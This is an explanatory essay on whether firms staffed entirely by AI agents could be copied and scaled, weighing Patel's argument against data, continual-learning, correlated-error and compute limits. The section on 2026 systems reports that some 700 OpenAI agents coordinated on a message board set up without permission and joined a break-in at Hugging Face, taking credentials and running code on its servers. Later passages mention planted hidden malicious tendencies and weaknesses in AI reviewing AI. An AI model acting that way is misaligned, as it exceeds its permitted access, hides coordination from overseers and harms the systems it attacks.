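# Could a Firm Staffed Entirely by AI Be Copied and Scaled, and What Would Limit It?

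## The claim and the terms it uses

An all-AI firm is a company in which AI systems do all the work and all the management, though people may still own it. The idea is interesting because of how such a firm might grow. A human company that wants to double in size has to find people, hire them and teach them the business, and the best people are scarce at any salary. An all-AI firm might instead grow by buying more computers and running more copies of its existing staff.

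The claim in this form comes from Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). Patel hosts a podcast, much of it about AI, and he developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study the economics of AI. *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, recommended the essay that January.

Patel starts from the very large assumption that AGIs (artificial general intelligences) will exist, and asks what the world will look like once they do. By AGIs he means descendants of today's language models that can do basically anything a person can do. He thinks most people who expect such systems picture a clever assistant for everybody that never sleeps, and so overlook the advantages AGIs would have simply because they are software.

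He calls the whole essay casual speculation and puts 25% on it being roughly right about how firms of AGIs will work. That estimate assumes AGIs exist, so it doesn't cover how likely anyone is to build them, or when.

His main example is Google with a million AI software engineers. They match Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two of the most admired engineers in Google's history, in skill, judgment and unwritten know-how. Because the company pays to train such a worker only once and spreads the cost over thousands of copies, it can afford to give each one an education that no human has time for, including a doctorate in every relevant field and close knowledge of all the code the company relies on. It can also copy whole teams and set a proven group to work on a thousand projects at once.

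Patel says Google has 200,000 employees, far more than its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can oversee. An "AI Sundar" (a system with a chief executive's abilities, not a scan of Pichai's brain) could replace all 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself, which would review every change to the code and answer every customer's message. A central AI, "mega-Sundar", would sit above them, learn from everything the copies see, and simulate what would happen under different strategies. Patel says this would be worth $100 billion a year in computing because a single strategic insight could be worth billions, though the only figure he insists on is "more than one" billion. $100 billion would pay each of Google's 200,000 employees $500,000 a year.

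### Models, copies and agents

The AI systems are developed from large language models. Such a model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces in response to any text it receives. Developers set the weights through training. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. This is repeated over an enormous body of writing. Later rounds of training reward the model for completing tasks. The weights stay fixed after training ends. Running the finished model to do work is called inference, and the $100 billion for mega-Sundar is the cost of inference.

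Models read and write in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word memo is roughly 1,000 tokens. Providers charge for inference by the token. An AI worker's closest equivalent to a wage is therefore the number of tokens a job takes multiplied by the price per token.

While it works, a model has a context that contains its instructions, the documents it needs, the conversation so far, and any notes it has made. The weights contain none of this. If a firm loads the same weights onto two sets of chips and gives one copy a customer's complaint and the other a bug report, the copies will have the same skills but different contexts. In a human employee, skills and context are mixed together in one head, which is partly why "copying an employee" sounds simpler than it is.

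The employees of an all-AI firm would be agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and use tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account. A model by itself only turns text into text, so it writes a command and ordinary software carries it out. The software adds the result to the model's context, and the model writes the next command.

All of this runs on compute, which means the capacity of chips to do calculations and, more loosely, the chips, data centres and power stations that supply it. Patel writes that once a firm has one engineer of Dean's quality, "the marginal copy costs pennies", but he also writes that the cost of filling a role will be the compute the AI consumes. These statements are consistent only if they are about different things. Copying the file of weights costs almost nothing, but running the copy takes chips and electricity, and running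 a million copies for a day takes a million times as much as running one.

### The argument in seven premises

Patel does not number his steps. Laid end to end they come to seven premises, and a firm could grow by copying its staff only as far as all seven hold:

1. A firm can copy a working AI employee whole, including what that employee has learned on the job.
2. Money buys compute at a roughly steady price, even when the firm buys a great deal of it.
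3. Compute buys working hours, and enough of them to staff a large company.
4. Those hours can match the work of the best people.
5. Output keeps rising as the firm adds copies.
6. The firm can act in the world without people. It can get hold of the data and tools it needs, make contracts, and have physical things done.
7. Buyers exist for what it makes.

Assuming that AIs can do anything a person can only partly settles whether the firm could be copied and scaled, because the assumption covers the quality of the work but not its price. An AI that needed compute costing ten times Dean's salary to match him would satisfy the assumption, but no firm would want a million copies of it. The assumption also doesn't imply that chips or electricity would be easier to buy, or that the firm would have more customers.

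Patel argues most strongly that such a firm could be copied and that its output would keep rising. He follows the essayist Gwern Branwen, who holds that successful corporations fail to reproduce because they consist of people. Patel gives two reasons why output would rise. AIs could send one another their internal numerical states instead of words, so very little would be lost in communication. A workforce of copies would also have no private ambitions, which would remove the principal-agent problem, the loss that arises when those doing the work have different aims or information from those they do it for. But he expects this problem to get worse between the AIs that run the company and its shareholders, because the AIs would know everything about the business and the shareholders almost nothing.

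He says much less about how the firm acts in the world. In one passage, a copy of an "AI Elon" works as the mechanic at a car dealership, a job that also requires physical work. He does acknowledge that a lack of data could limit a firm. In his example, General Motors could clone any number of Tesla engineers and still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving data behind it. If he is right, copying a company's staff isn't enough to copy its business, and its own data becomes its main protection against rivals who can copy staff just as easily.

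Patel gives even less attention to buyers. He relies on profit and loss to keep a huge firm's internal plans realistic (one of his reasons for doubting that a single firm must take over the economy), which assumes there are paying customers. A reader commenting under the essay objected that when Google replaces an engineer, the rest of the economy loses a customer.

If the seven premises were independent and somebody gave each of them 82%, the chance of all seven holding would be about 25%, so a person can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. Patel's own figure is also 25%, but the match is a coincidence, since his figure covers a somewhat different set of claims and the premises are not independent (cheap compute, for one, makes several of them easier to satisfy). Most of the premises can also hold in part. The price of compute might stay steady for a firm that buys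 a thousandth of the world's supply and climb steeply for one that tries to buy a tenth. A premise that fails gradually like this limits how large the firm can grow without making it impossible.

It also matters whether a piece of evidence is about what would follow if AIs could do anything a person can, or about what the systems of 2025 and 2026 can do. If an agent mishandles a purchase order in 2026, that does not refute Patel, who assumes AIs that don't fail in this way. Likewise, an argument that flawless AI workers would scale well is not a reason to invest in a company that runs on today's AIs.

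### Which firms count

Several existing kinds of company superficially resemble all-AI firms. The most common is the one-person company that uses agents. *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026) describes Maor Shlomo, who had spent seven years building a business of over 100 people and then wanted to see what he could do without employees. In four months he built Base44, a service that turns plain descriptions into working software. Within a month of its launch in February 2025 it was bringing in nearly $1.5 million, and in June Wix bought it for $80 million. Shlomo's agents sorted users' feedback, looked for flaws in the interface and tested the product, but he managed the company himself. He shut down his customer-support bot after two weeks because he found he needed to read the complaints himself, and for months he woke every two or three hours at night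 to check that the servers were still up. He sold the company in part because he knew too little about consumer marketing.

A company with no employees is not necessarily an automated one. Nolan cites US Census Bureau figures from 2022, before any of the current agents existed, that count 29.8 million American businesses without employees. Their combined revenue was about $1.7 trillion, or some $57,000 each. *No employees and prototypes within days* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports a more striking case. Helena Gagern, who runs a venture fund in San Francisco, recalls an entrepreneur whose start-up had no employees but already had a drug in animal testing, with AI agents driving the choice of disease, the research and the trial design. The account is second-hand and doesn't name the firm. Even if it is accurate, the firm has a founder, which makes it an impressive one-person company rather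 than a fully automated one.

The founder matters because nobody can copy him. One London entrepreneur told The Irish Times that he and his only partner each keep five screens of agents working, including overnight, and that constantly checking the output and setting new tasks can be exhausting. Ten times as many agents would give them ten times as much to check, unless the agents could also do the checking, in which case the company would be on its way to becoming an all-AI firm.

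A human firm with an AI manager is the opposite case. According to *Köper hela företaget*, on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, Amazon tested software that moved warehouse workers between tasks every three minutes, hoping to save up to seven million working hours a year. Several warehouse managers asked engineers to switch it off because it ignored individual workers' strengths and weaknesses. (Amazon says the complaints came from a few managers early in the trial.) However good such software becomes, copying it doesn't add workers, so the company still has to hire people to expand.

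These forms could arrive in a different order from the one Patel's essay suggests. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional piece on the Effective Altruism Forum that is not meant as a prediction, companies automate one task after another with brief calls to specialised systems, so there is never a general-purpose AI employee to copy. The first corporations without human workers appear in 2032, but they are mostly gimmicks, and their human boards do much of the managing. Management without humans spreads over the following years, often in firms that keep some human employees, and nearly every country still requires human directors in 2041. If events went that way, the first premise would matter less than Patel thinks, because a firm would be copying a set of procedures rather than a star engineer.

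The latest company to claim something close to an all-AI firm is Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up. On 9 November 2026 it introduced Steve, a network of agents that it bills as the world's first AI chief executive, and said that Steve was running three small digital businesses autonomously. Its press release also states that a human owner sets the direction and makes the business-critical decisions. Before Steve acts, separate software checks the planned action against the owner's rules, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and ask to see anything larger. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one business has more than doubled its monthly revenue, one remains 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. Skyfall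 supplied all of these figures.

Steve falls short of the strict definition of an all-AI firm. Human ownership doesn't disqualify it, but an owner who approves individual decisions is doing some of the managing. How much depends on how often the work has to wait for a person, which Skyfall's announcement leaves out. Skyfall's technical chief, Kaheer Suleman, seems content with Steve falling short. Dagens PS quotes him as saying that people should always remain responsible to some extent.

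The abilities of 2026 systems are too uneven for a single measure to describe how far they are from what Patel assumes. In July, some 700 of OpenAI's agents, which had been coordinating through a message board they had set up without permission, took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They obtained credentials and ran code on its live servers, as Raj (2026) recounts in *AI will reach superhuman ability across digital tasks by 2027*. That took skill on a large scale, yet founders who use agents every day still check the agents' work. When business students at New York University tried to build start-ups with agents in 2025, their professor told Nolan, the AI handled separate tasks well but could not replace specialists' judgment. The tools have improved a good deal since. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company and has reason to be bullish, told his followers in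 August 2026 that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027, but even his forecast leaves out physical work.

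## What copying an AI worker reproduces and what it leaves out

Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* quotes Gwern Branwen asking why excellent corporations don't clone themselves. Gwern answers that corporations undergo selection, since they differ, compete and go bankrupt, but can't replicate because they "are made of people". If they could, we might expect every company today to descend from some superb firm of fifty years ago. A fast-growing strain of bacteria takes over a dish because its offspring are almost identical to it. When a company opens a new office, it hires new people, and how much they resemble the parent company depends on who happened to apply. Gwern suspects that a company may not even be able to replicate itself over time, which would explain why lean young firms become slow and rigid.

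Franchising mostly supports Gwern, though it looks like a counterexample. It shows that a human business copies well to the extent that it doesn't matter who works there. Fast-food chains have tens of thousands of nearly identical restaurants, many of them owned by people who never met the founder. The chains managed this by reducing what had to be copied. They put the recipes, the kitchen layout and the routine of each shift into a manual, and they design the jobs so that a newcomer can learn them quickly. Nobody franchises a great research laboratory, because a manual would have to leave out most of what makes it great.

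Turning a person's skill into a form that can be copied can take a long time. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji (then OpenAI's chief economist), Rock and Talamàs, retells a well-known case. In 1985 engineers at Matsushita were trying to build a home bread-making machine, but the dough kept baking unevenly, and X-rays comparing its loaves with a professional's didn't help. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, spent months as an apprentice to the head baker of an Osaka hotel, watching him stretch and twist the dough and practising the motion herself. She and the engineers needed another year to build the motion into the machine, after which every machine could do it.

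An AI worker's skills can be copied from the start, as Tanaka's eventually could. Chatterji et al. use the term "machine-tacit knowledge" for skills that a model has but can't put into words. These skills are stored in the model's weights, so anyone who copies the file copies them too, without having to understand them. This removes Gwern's obstacle for skill, but leaves open how much of an employee's value is skill.

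### Seven things that make an AI worker productive

| | Does it copy? | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| Skills in the weights | Yes, exactly | Every running copy needs its own share of compute |
| Context and saved notes | Yes | Copies start to differ as soon as they get different work |
| Tools and instructions | Yes | The accounts and licences behind a tool may not come with it |
| Team structure | Yes | A team that suited one project may not suit the next |
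| Exclusive data | Inside the firm only | Copying creates no new data |
| Customer relationships | Only the records of them | A thousand salespeople don't bring a thousand times the customers |
| Reputation | No | All copies share one, so a bad mistake by any of them hurts the rest |

Patel's examples of teams worth copying include PayPal's early staff and the young SpaceX. Copying such a team would reproduce its roles and working habits, but it is less clear that it would reproduce its success. A team remembered as brilliant was probably also lucky, and a thousand copies of the PayPal team would be starting in a world where PayPal already exists.

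Copying an AI worker makes hiring less uncertain. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, compares the job market to the market for used cars, where buyers can't easily tell a good car from a bad one. An employer who starts another copy of a model it has already tested knows much better what it is getting. The copy also becomes productive quickly because it can read years of company messages in minutes.

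Copies also share the cost of training. If a firm spends *F* on training a worker and *c* a year on running each copy, then *N* copies cost *F*/*N* + *c* each in the first year. Suppose, for illustration, that training costs $1 billion and running a copy costs $50,000 a year. A single copy then costs just over $1 billion, a thousand copies cost $1.05 million each, 100,000 cost $60,000 each, and a million cost $51,000 each. Doubling to two million copies saves only another $500 each. Chatterji and his co-authors describe this as turning scarce talent into an input with a high fixed cost and almost no marginal cost, but that description omits the cost of running each copy.

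A firm can use the same arithmetic to decide which expertise is worth training in. A $10 million course in the company's own code adds only $100 to the cost of each of 100,000 engineers, but spending the same amount on a skill that only five copies will use adds $2 million to each. Much of what makes an employee valuable is knowledge that only a few people need.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

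Patel describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether each dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook image-classification problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel doesn't dispute that such training would work, but he argues that it wouldn't be worthwhile, because this lab prepares its slides in its own way and the next small task would need another custom training run. A new human colleague would learn such a task from a few corrections.

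Firms leave some of this knowledge unrecorded because it is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit, meaning that people have it but can't put it into words. A senior lawyer, for example, develops an instinct for hard cases and can't explain it. People could record the rest, such as which customer always threatens to leave and never does, but they don't bother because everyone who needs it already works in the same room or because it will be out of date before anybody reads it.

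If AIs could do anything a person can, they could learn on the job as a new hire does. People take most of what they learn home with them, but an all-AI firm could keep a record of it, because nearly everything its agents read and write passes through software that can log it. The log may still leave out why an action was the right one. The firm would also have to do the work before it had the log, which is why General Motors, in Patel's example, can't catch up with Tesla just by cloning engineers, since adding engineers doesn't make cars wear out faster. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, includes the need for data and the speed of the outside world in a list of factors that matter alongside intelligence, which Chatterji and his co-authors cite.

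Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* responds to the worry that data will hold such firms back because automating the economy would require millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take decades to collect. It argues that this is true of today's learning algorithms, but that AIs that are superhuman at AI research could invent one that needs far fewer examples. Patel finds it very hard to believe that automated researchers who lack a child's basic learning abilities will discover what people have been looking for since the field began. The disagreement is about whether one can be a great AI researcher without being a good learner, and nobody has settled it. Even if Forethought is right, a better learner would still need some examples of how a particular lab prepares its slides.

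The other reply is that exclusive knowledge may not stay exclusive. Chatterji and his co-authors ask, but don't answer, how long a very capable AI would take to work out a competitor's valuable secrets. The AI seems more likely to succeed with a secret recipe, which a clever outsider can reconstruct from the product, than with ten million hours of driving records.

### What current models can learn on the job

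*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a model's weights and its context, which can hold hundreds of pages, as two superhuman kinds of memory. But what the model learns in its context doesn't change its weights, so the lesson is lost when the session ends unless someone saved it as text. The model lacks what researchers call continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training.

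Patel ran into the problem when he tried to use models for his own podcast. In June 2025 he wrote on his site, Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), that he had spent probably over a hundred hours building small tools for jobs like tidying transcripts, and rated the models five out of ten. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad. Its suggestions became good after he rewrote those paragraphs and told it what was wrong, but it retained none of this in the next session. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, compresses long sessions into summaries, but Patel found that it would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

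He compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending her away at her first mistake, and giving written notes to the next beginner, who couldn't learn to play from them however good they were.

The comparison fits many skills, but it slightly understates what a firm could do with copies. Instead of sending the student away, a firm could save an agent's entire context once the agent understands the job, then start a thousand copies from that point. No employer can do this with human workers. But it works only for as much experience as fits in the context, which may be enough for a project but probably isn't enough for a career.

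Two commenters on Patel's post disagree with him. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what training by reward already does to a model. He thinks current AIs are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but that these are differences of degree and AIs are improving at both. He also suspects that simple additional training would fix Patel's podcast problems, and that something other than a lack of on-the-job learning holds models back on most useful tasks. The other commenter, who had worked on the AI 2027 forecast, expected a clumsy version of on-the-job learning to come first, with developers retraining the model on records of its real work every week and later every day.

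Commentators disagree more about when AI will achieve continual learning than about what it lacks now. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does, while the AI 2027 commenter gave even odds for the end of 2028. In December Patel wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, with partial versions appearing sooner. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports more optimism at Anthropic. Amodei said the company had some evidence that the problem is easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Both have a commercial interest in being right. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from the summer of 2026, Patel still writes as though continual learning hasn't arrived.

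Patel's original essay assumes AIs that can do whatever people can, including learning on the job. But for a company that wants to copy its best agent in 2026, the lack of continual learning matters a lot. The company can copy everything the agent learned in training, along with any saved notes and context, but it has no good way to turn a year of the agent's work into skill.

### Pooling what the copies learn

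Patel claims that copies of an AI worker could merge what they know. Mega-Sundar, the central AI of his imagined Google, sends out specialised copies and takes in what they learn through written summaries, shared internal states or direct changes to its weights. He expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

Written summaries work today, and they lose things, as Claude Code's did. They are also roughly what human organisations already use.

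Sharing internal states, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next, is more speculative. Exact copies have an advantage because the same numbers play the same role in each. Sharing might even be possible between different models, since recent research has translated between the numerical codes that different models assign to a text. But conveying a text's meaning is much simpler than conveying how to do a job. Patel himself wonders in a footnote whether agents would do better to keep using something like words, since compressing a thought forces one to decide what matters in it.

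Pooling the records of many copies and training one set of weights on them already works. Tesla's self-driving model can learn this way from the driving of millions of customers, and a firm could do the same with its agents' logs. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, suggested to Patel that specialised agents could do jobs and periodically send what they have learned to a central model, which would train on all of it together. Merging copies whose weights have already changed separately is harder. Each copy's training has altered many of the same weights for different reasons, and adding the changes together can damage what both copies learned. Researchers have had some success averaging closely related models on narrow tasks. Patel concedes that pooling may be the harder technical problem and predicts that somebody will eventually solve it, but he doesn't say how. His original claim that a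 firm could perfectly preserve and share the tacit knowledge of millions of copies remains conjecture.

Even if merging worked, separate learning would be expensive because the copies would no longer share the same weights. A chip that generates text has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and one fetch can serve thousands of copies at once if they all use the same weights. Patel roughly estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 pieces of text at the same time, and that a lone user with a private set of weights might need over 100 times as much compute for the same work. By that estimate, a firm running 10,000 copies could efficiently run about four separately trained versions of its staff. Small add-on weights would reduce the extra compute, if they can hold what a copy has learned.

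Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, think a firm could gain a great deal from pooling what its agents learn. The agents' work generates training data, the data improve the agents, and the firm can copy every improvement to all of them, so its costs keep falling as it grows. Hadfield and Koh argue that this loop needn't run into the diminishing returns that economists have found when companies use more data to make predictions. Patel expects diminishing returns anyway. He writes that the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth is unlikely to see something important that the other 999,999 missed. He seems right about consultants, because most clients' problems resemble those of earlier clients. But in a job where rare events matter most, such as running a power grid, even the millionth copy might well see something new.

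Pooling experience also spreads bad lessons. Patel asks how a developer could stop users from planting a hidden malicious tendency in a model that learns from everyone it works with. Unlike a firm with one bad human employee, a firm that merges its AI copies' experience every night could spread one copy's terrible idea to the whole workforce by morning.

### Why copies miss the same things

Copies of a model have the same misconceptions because they have the same weights. Different contexts and random variation in wording change some of their answers, but a copy checking another copy's work still tends to miss the errors they share. Hadfield and Koh point out that such errors don't average out across many copies. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) builds its model of AI teams on the same premise, and adds that shared errors can outweigh what a team gains by combining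 its members' answers.

Most measurements compare different models, which should err together less than copies of one model do. The largest, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and looked only at cases where two models were both wrong. The two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second comparison, of 349 models on 12,032 leaderboard questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made the same mistake more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Faulty answer keys may explain part of the agreement among accurate models, because models that correctly answer a question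 with a wrong key are counted as making the same mistake. Even so, the finding gives reason to doubt that better models will have more varied weaknesses.

For a firm, this matters most when AIs check other AIs, as they do for every code change in Patel's Google. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested teams in which one model writes code and a panel of others reviews it. The teams reduced the rate of security flaws by up to half. But the reviewers grew more overconfident with each round, and after judging a program fit to use, they kept missing flaws that the writer reintroduced. Several of those flaws, including one that lets an attacker redirect users to another site, recurred regardless of which model wrote the code.

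Adding reviewers helps less than one would think. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent opinions a panel of *k* models is worth when their errors have an average correlation of 0.391, as they did in its tests:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.391)

Nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and the first five already supply 1.96. Adding more such judges would never raise the total above about 2.6. If copies of a single model had a correlation of 0.8, a hypothetical but plausible figure, a million of them would be equivalent to 1.25 independent votes.

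Buying AI reviewers from several suppliers may do little to stop them from making the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, on one standard test, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a weaker, freely downloadable one reduced the correlation to 0.07, though more independent panels weren't always more accurate. Relying on average correlations can also lead a firm to underestimate the risk that every model is wrong at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all failed on the same 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%, which is 30 times the 0.11% that a standard statistical model predicted from their average correlation.

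Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of them, but the vote didn't identify which one.

Strategy has the same problem. Mega-Sundar is supposed to earn its $100 billion by simulating a thousand futures, but simulations run by one model all share its biases. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. All three overestimated how often the answer would be yes, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro compares with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The models are now old, and the comparison is loose because the human range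 comes from other research and because a surprising outcome pushes every sensible forecaster's error in the same direction. Human managers' judgments aren't fully independent either, since managers go to the same schools and read the same reports.

Learning on the job might eventually help, since Patel expects AI minds to become more diverse once they learn from different experiences. A firm could keep a few separately trained versions of its staff to get second opinions. It would lose some of the savings from running identical copies, and the opinions still wouldn't be fully independent, because all the versions would come from the same original model.

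## How fast money can be turned into compute

Patel's argument depends on money buying compute at a fairly steady price, since every extra copy needs chips to run on. In 2026 the price wasn't steady, and whether it rose or fell depended on how a firm paid.

A firm can build data centres, rent chips by the hour, or pay a model provider by the token. Over the year, building became more expensive, while chip rents rose until the autumn and then fell slightly. Tokens became much cheaper. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in November that their price had fallen nearly 60% since May, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

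Token prices, which seem to matter most to an all-AI firm, may not stay this low. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes their fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that the industry's costs exceed what it charges by a widening margin. A company can't keep growing on its suppliers' losses forever, so the cost of compute is a better long-term guide.

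### Where each dollar goes

In June 2026 the brokerage Bernstein estimated that a data centre drawing one gigawatt and built around Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, costs $47.3 billion, as 卜 reports in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant, and the industry measures sites in gigawatts because electricity limits how many chips they can run. The site holds 3,557 racks, each a cabinet with 72 AI processors, at about $9.1 million a rack. By Bernstein's figures, about 30% of the total cost goes on processors, 24% on memory and storage, 14% on networking, cooling and the rest of the rack, and 32% on land, the building and its electrical and mechanical plant.

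Other estimates are similar. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said $50 billion in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia GTC Berlin Keynote*. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, estimates $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, but its numbers match Bernstein's, including the count of 3,557 racks, so the estimate probably isn't independent. Bernstein's own estimate in November 2025 was only $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

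A gigawatt of Rubin does more work than a gigawatt of Blackwell, the generation before it, so the price of a calculation can fall even as the price of a data centre rises. Bernstein's two estimates imply that a rack and its share of the building went from $5.9 million to $13.3 million, while the rack's calculating speed rose 3.5 times, so a dollar buys roughly 50% more raw calculation. Nvidia claims a much larger gain, with about ten times as many tokens per megawatt and a tenth of the cost per token, according to *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026). Both could be right, because a rack's token output depends on more than raw speed, but the tenfold figure comes from the company selling the racks.

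By late 2026, processors no longer looked like the main bottleneck. Huang presented Rubin in January, and Nvidia shipped nearly $20 billion worth of it in the quarter that ended in October. JPMorgan expects the industry to ship 23.3 million new AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025 (cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*).

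Memory is in shorter supply. Bernstein expects the price of the fast memory beside each processor to rise from $16.6 per gigabyte to about $53 by 2027. Flash storage cost 11 times as much in May 2026 as at its low in April 2023. A shortage of the memory that serves the ordinary processors could also hold back construction. Memory and storage now cost about $3.2 million per rack, compared with $2 million at older prices, which adds more than $4 billion to the cost of each gigawatt. AI data centres buy so much memory that they have probably caused some of this increase.

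Installing the equipment takes months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large sites using satellite images and permits, allows 150 days between a finished roof and a working data centre. Huang said it takes four to five months from the arrival of the equipment to the first tokens, and that a new Nvidia product would cut this to one month. xAI has the fastest schedule for an entire campus, and aims to bring Colossus 2 in Memphis to a gigawatt in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). At Fairwater, another of the largest sites, Epoch AI expected 18 months between the opening of the first phase and completion.

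The main bottleneck seems to be getting finished buildings connected to enough power. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that permits and queues for grid connections affect returns more than energy prices or tax breaks do, and estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) also reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. In December, CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) warned that chip supply could outrun what data centres can install. Politics may slow construction further. Resistance to new data centres featured in November's American elections, and some Democrats want to restrict where companies can build them or halt construction altogether.

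### What the world's chips can produce

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text Nvidia's two main types of Blackwell chip, the GB200 and GB300, could generate. Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of them by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute. Epoch assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, an open model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, and that each request produces 1,000 output tokens. With 8,000 input tokens per request, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 25,000 they could produce 6 billion, and with 128,000 they could produce 500 million.

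So an input 16 times as long cuts the output by a factor of 40. A model has to process the whole input before it writes anything, relating each token to every earlier one. Sixteen times as much text contains about 256 times as many pairs of tokens, so the work grows faster than the text.

Long inputs also slow down the writing. The model keeps a cache of numbers for all the tokens it has processed so that it doesn't have to reprocess them for each new one. To write each token, the chips must fetch this cache from memory. Many copies can share a single fetch of the model's weights, as described earlier, but each needs the cache for its own context. Epoch calculates that a rack's total output grows with the number of users up to about 870 when each has 8,000 tokens of input, but only up to about 130 when each has 25,000.

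The agents in an all-AI firm would mostly work with long contexts, and copies started from an experienced agent's saved context would be especially expensive to run. But Epoch's lowest figure is probably too low for such a firm, because it is calculated as if every request were new. A provider can reuse the cache from an earlier request, and it could process a saved context once for all the copies that start from it.

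Epoch finds that capacity, for a fixed model and context length, is growing 3.4-fold a year. Demand is harder to measure. Google's token count and one estimate of the world total have both grown about tenfold a year. Epoch estimates current demand by assuming that every software engineer who uses AI daily uses as much as Meta staff reportedly do, or as much as Apple staff are reportedly allowed to. This gives between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

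If both trends held, the ratio of demand to capacity would grow by a factor of about 2.9 each year. If both started on the same day, with capacity at the 6 billion tokens a second for medium-length contexts, the high estimate of demand would overtake capacity in under five months and the low estimate in a little over three years. A twentyfold uncertainty about demand therefore moves the date of a shortage by less than three years, so getting the growth rates right matters more.

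Epoch acknowledges that these estimates are rough. It doesn't know how large the models that generate today's tokens are, or how much of the growth comes from small, cheap models. Providers also changed their prices over the period, which affected usage. More efficient models can do existing tasks with less compute, but they also make new tasks worth doing. Epoch also calculated capacity as if no Blackwell chips were used for training.

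Epoch's prediction that a crunch would raise the price of tokens from the largest models has proved half right. Chip rents did rise sharply. Customers renewing multi-year leases on Hopper chips, the generation before Blackwell, agreed to pay up to twice their old rate. Amazon raised its hourly price for the H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October, according to Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* But Anthropic's token prices nearly halved after late August, as Parekh notes, and customers didn't use enough extra tokens to make up for the lower prices. Total spending on AI has stalled, according to measurements that World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* cites, so it would be rash to assume that demand will keep growing tenfold a year.

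### Who is buying, and with whose money

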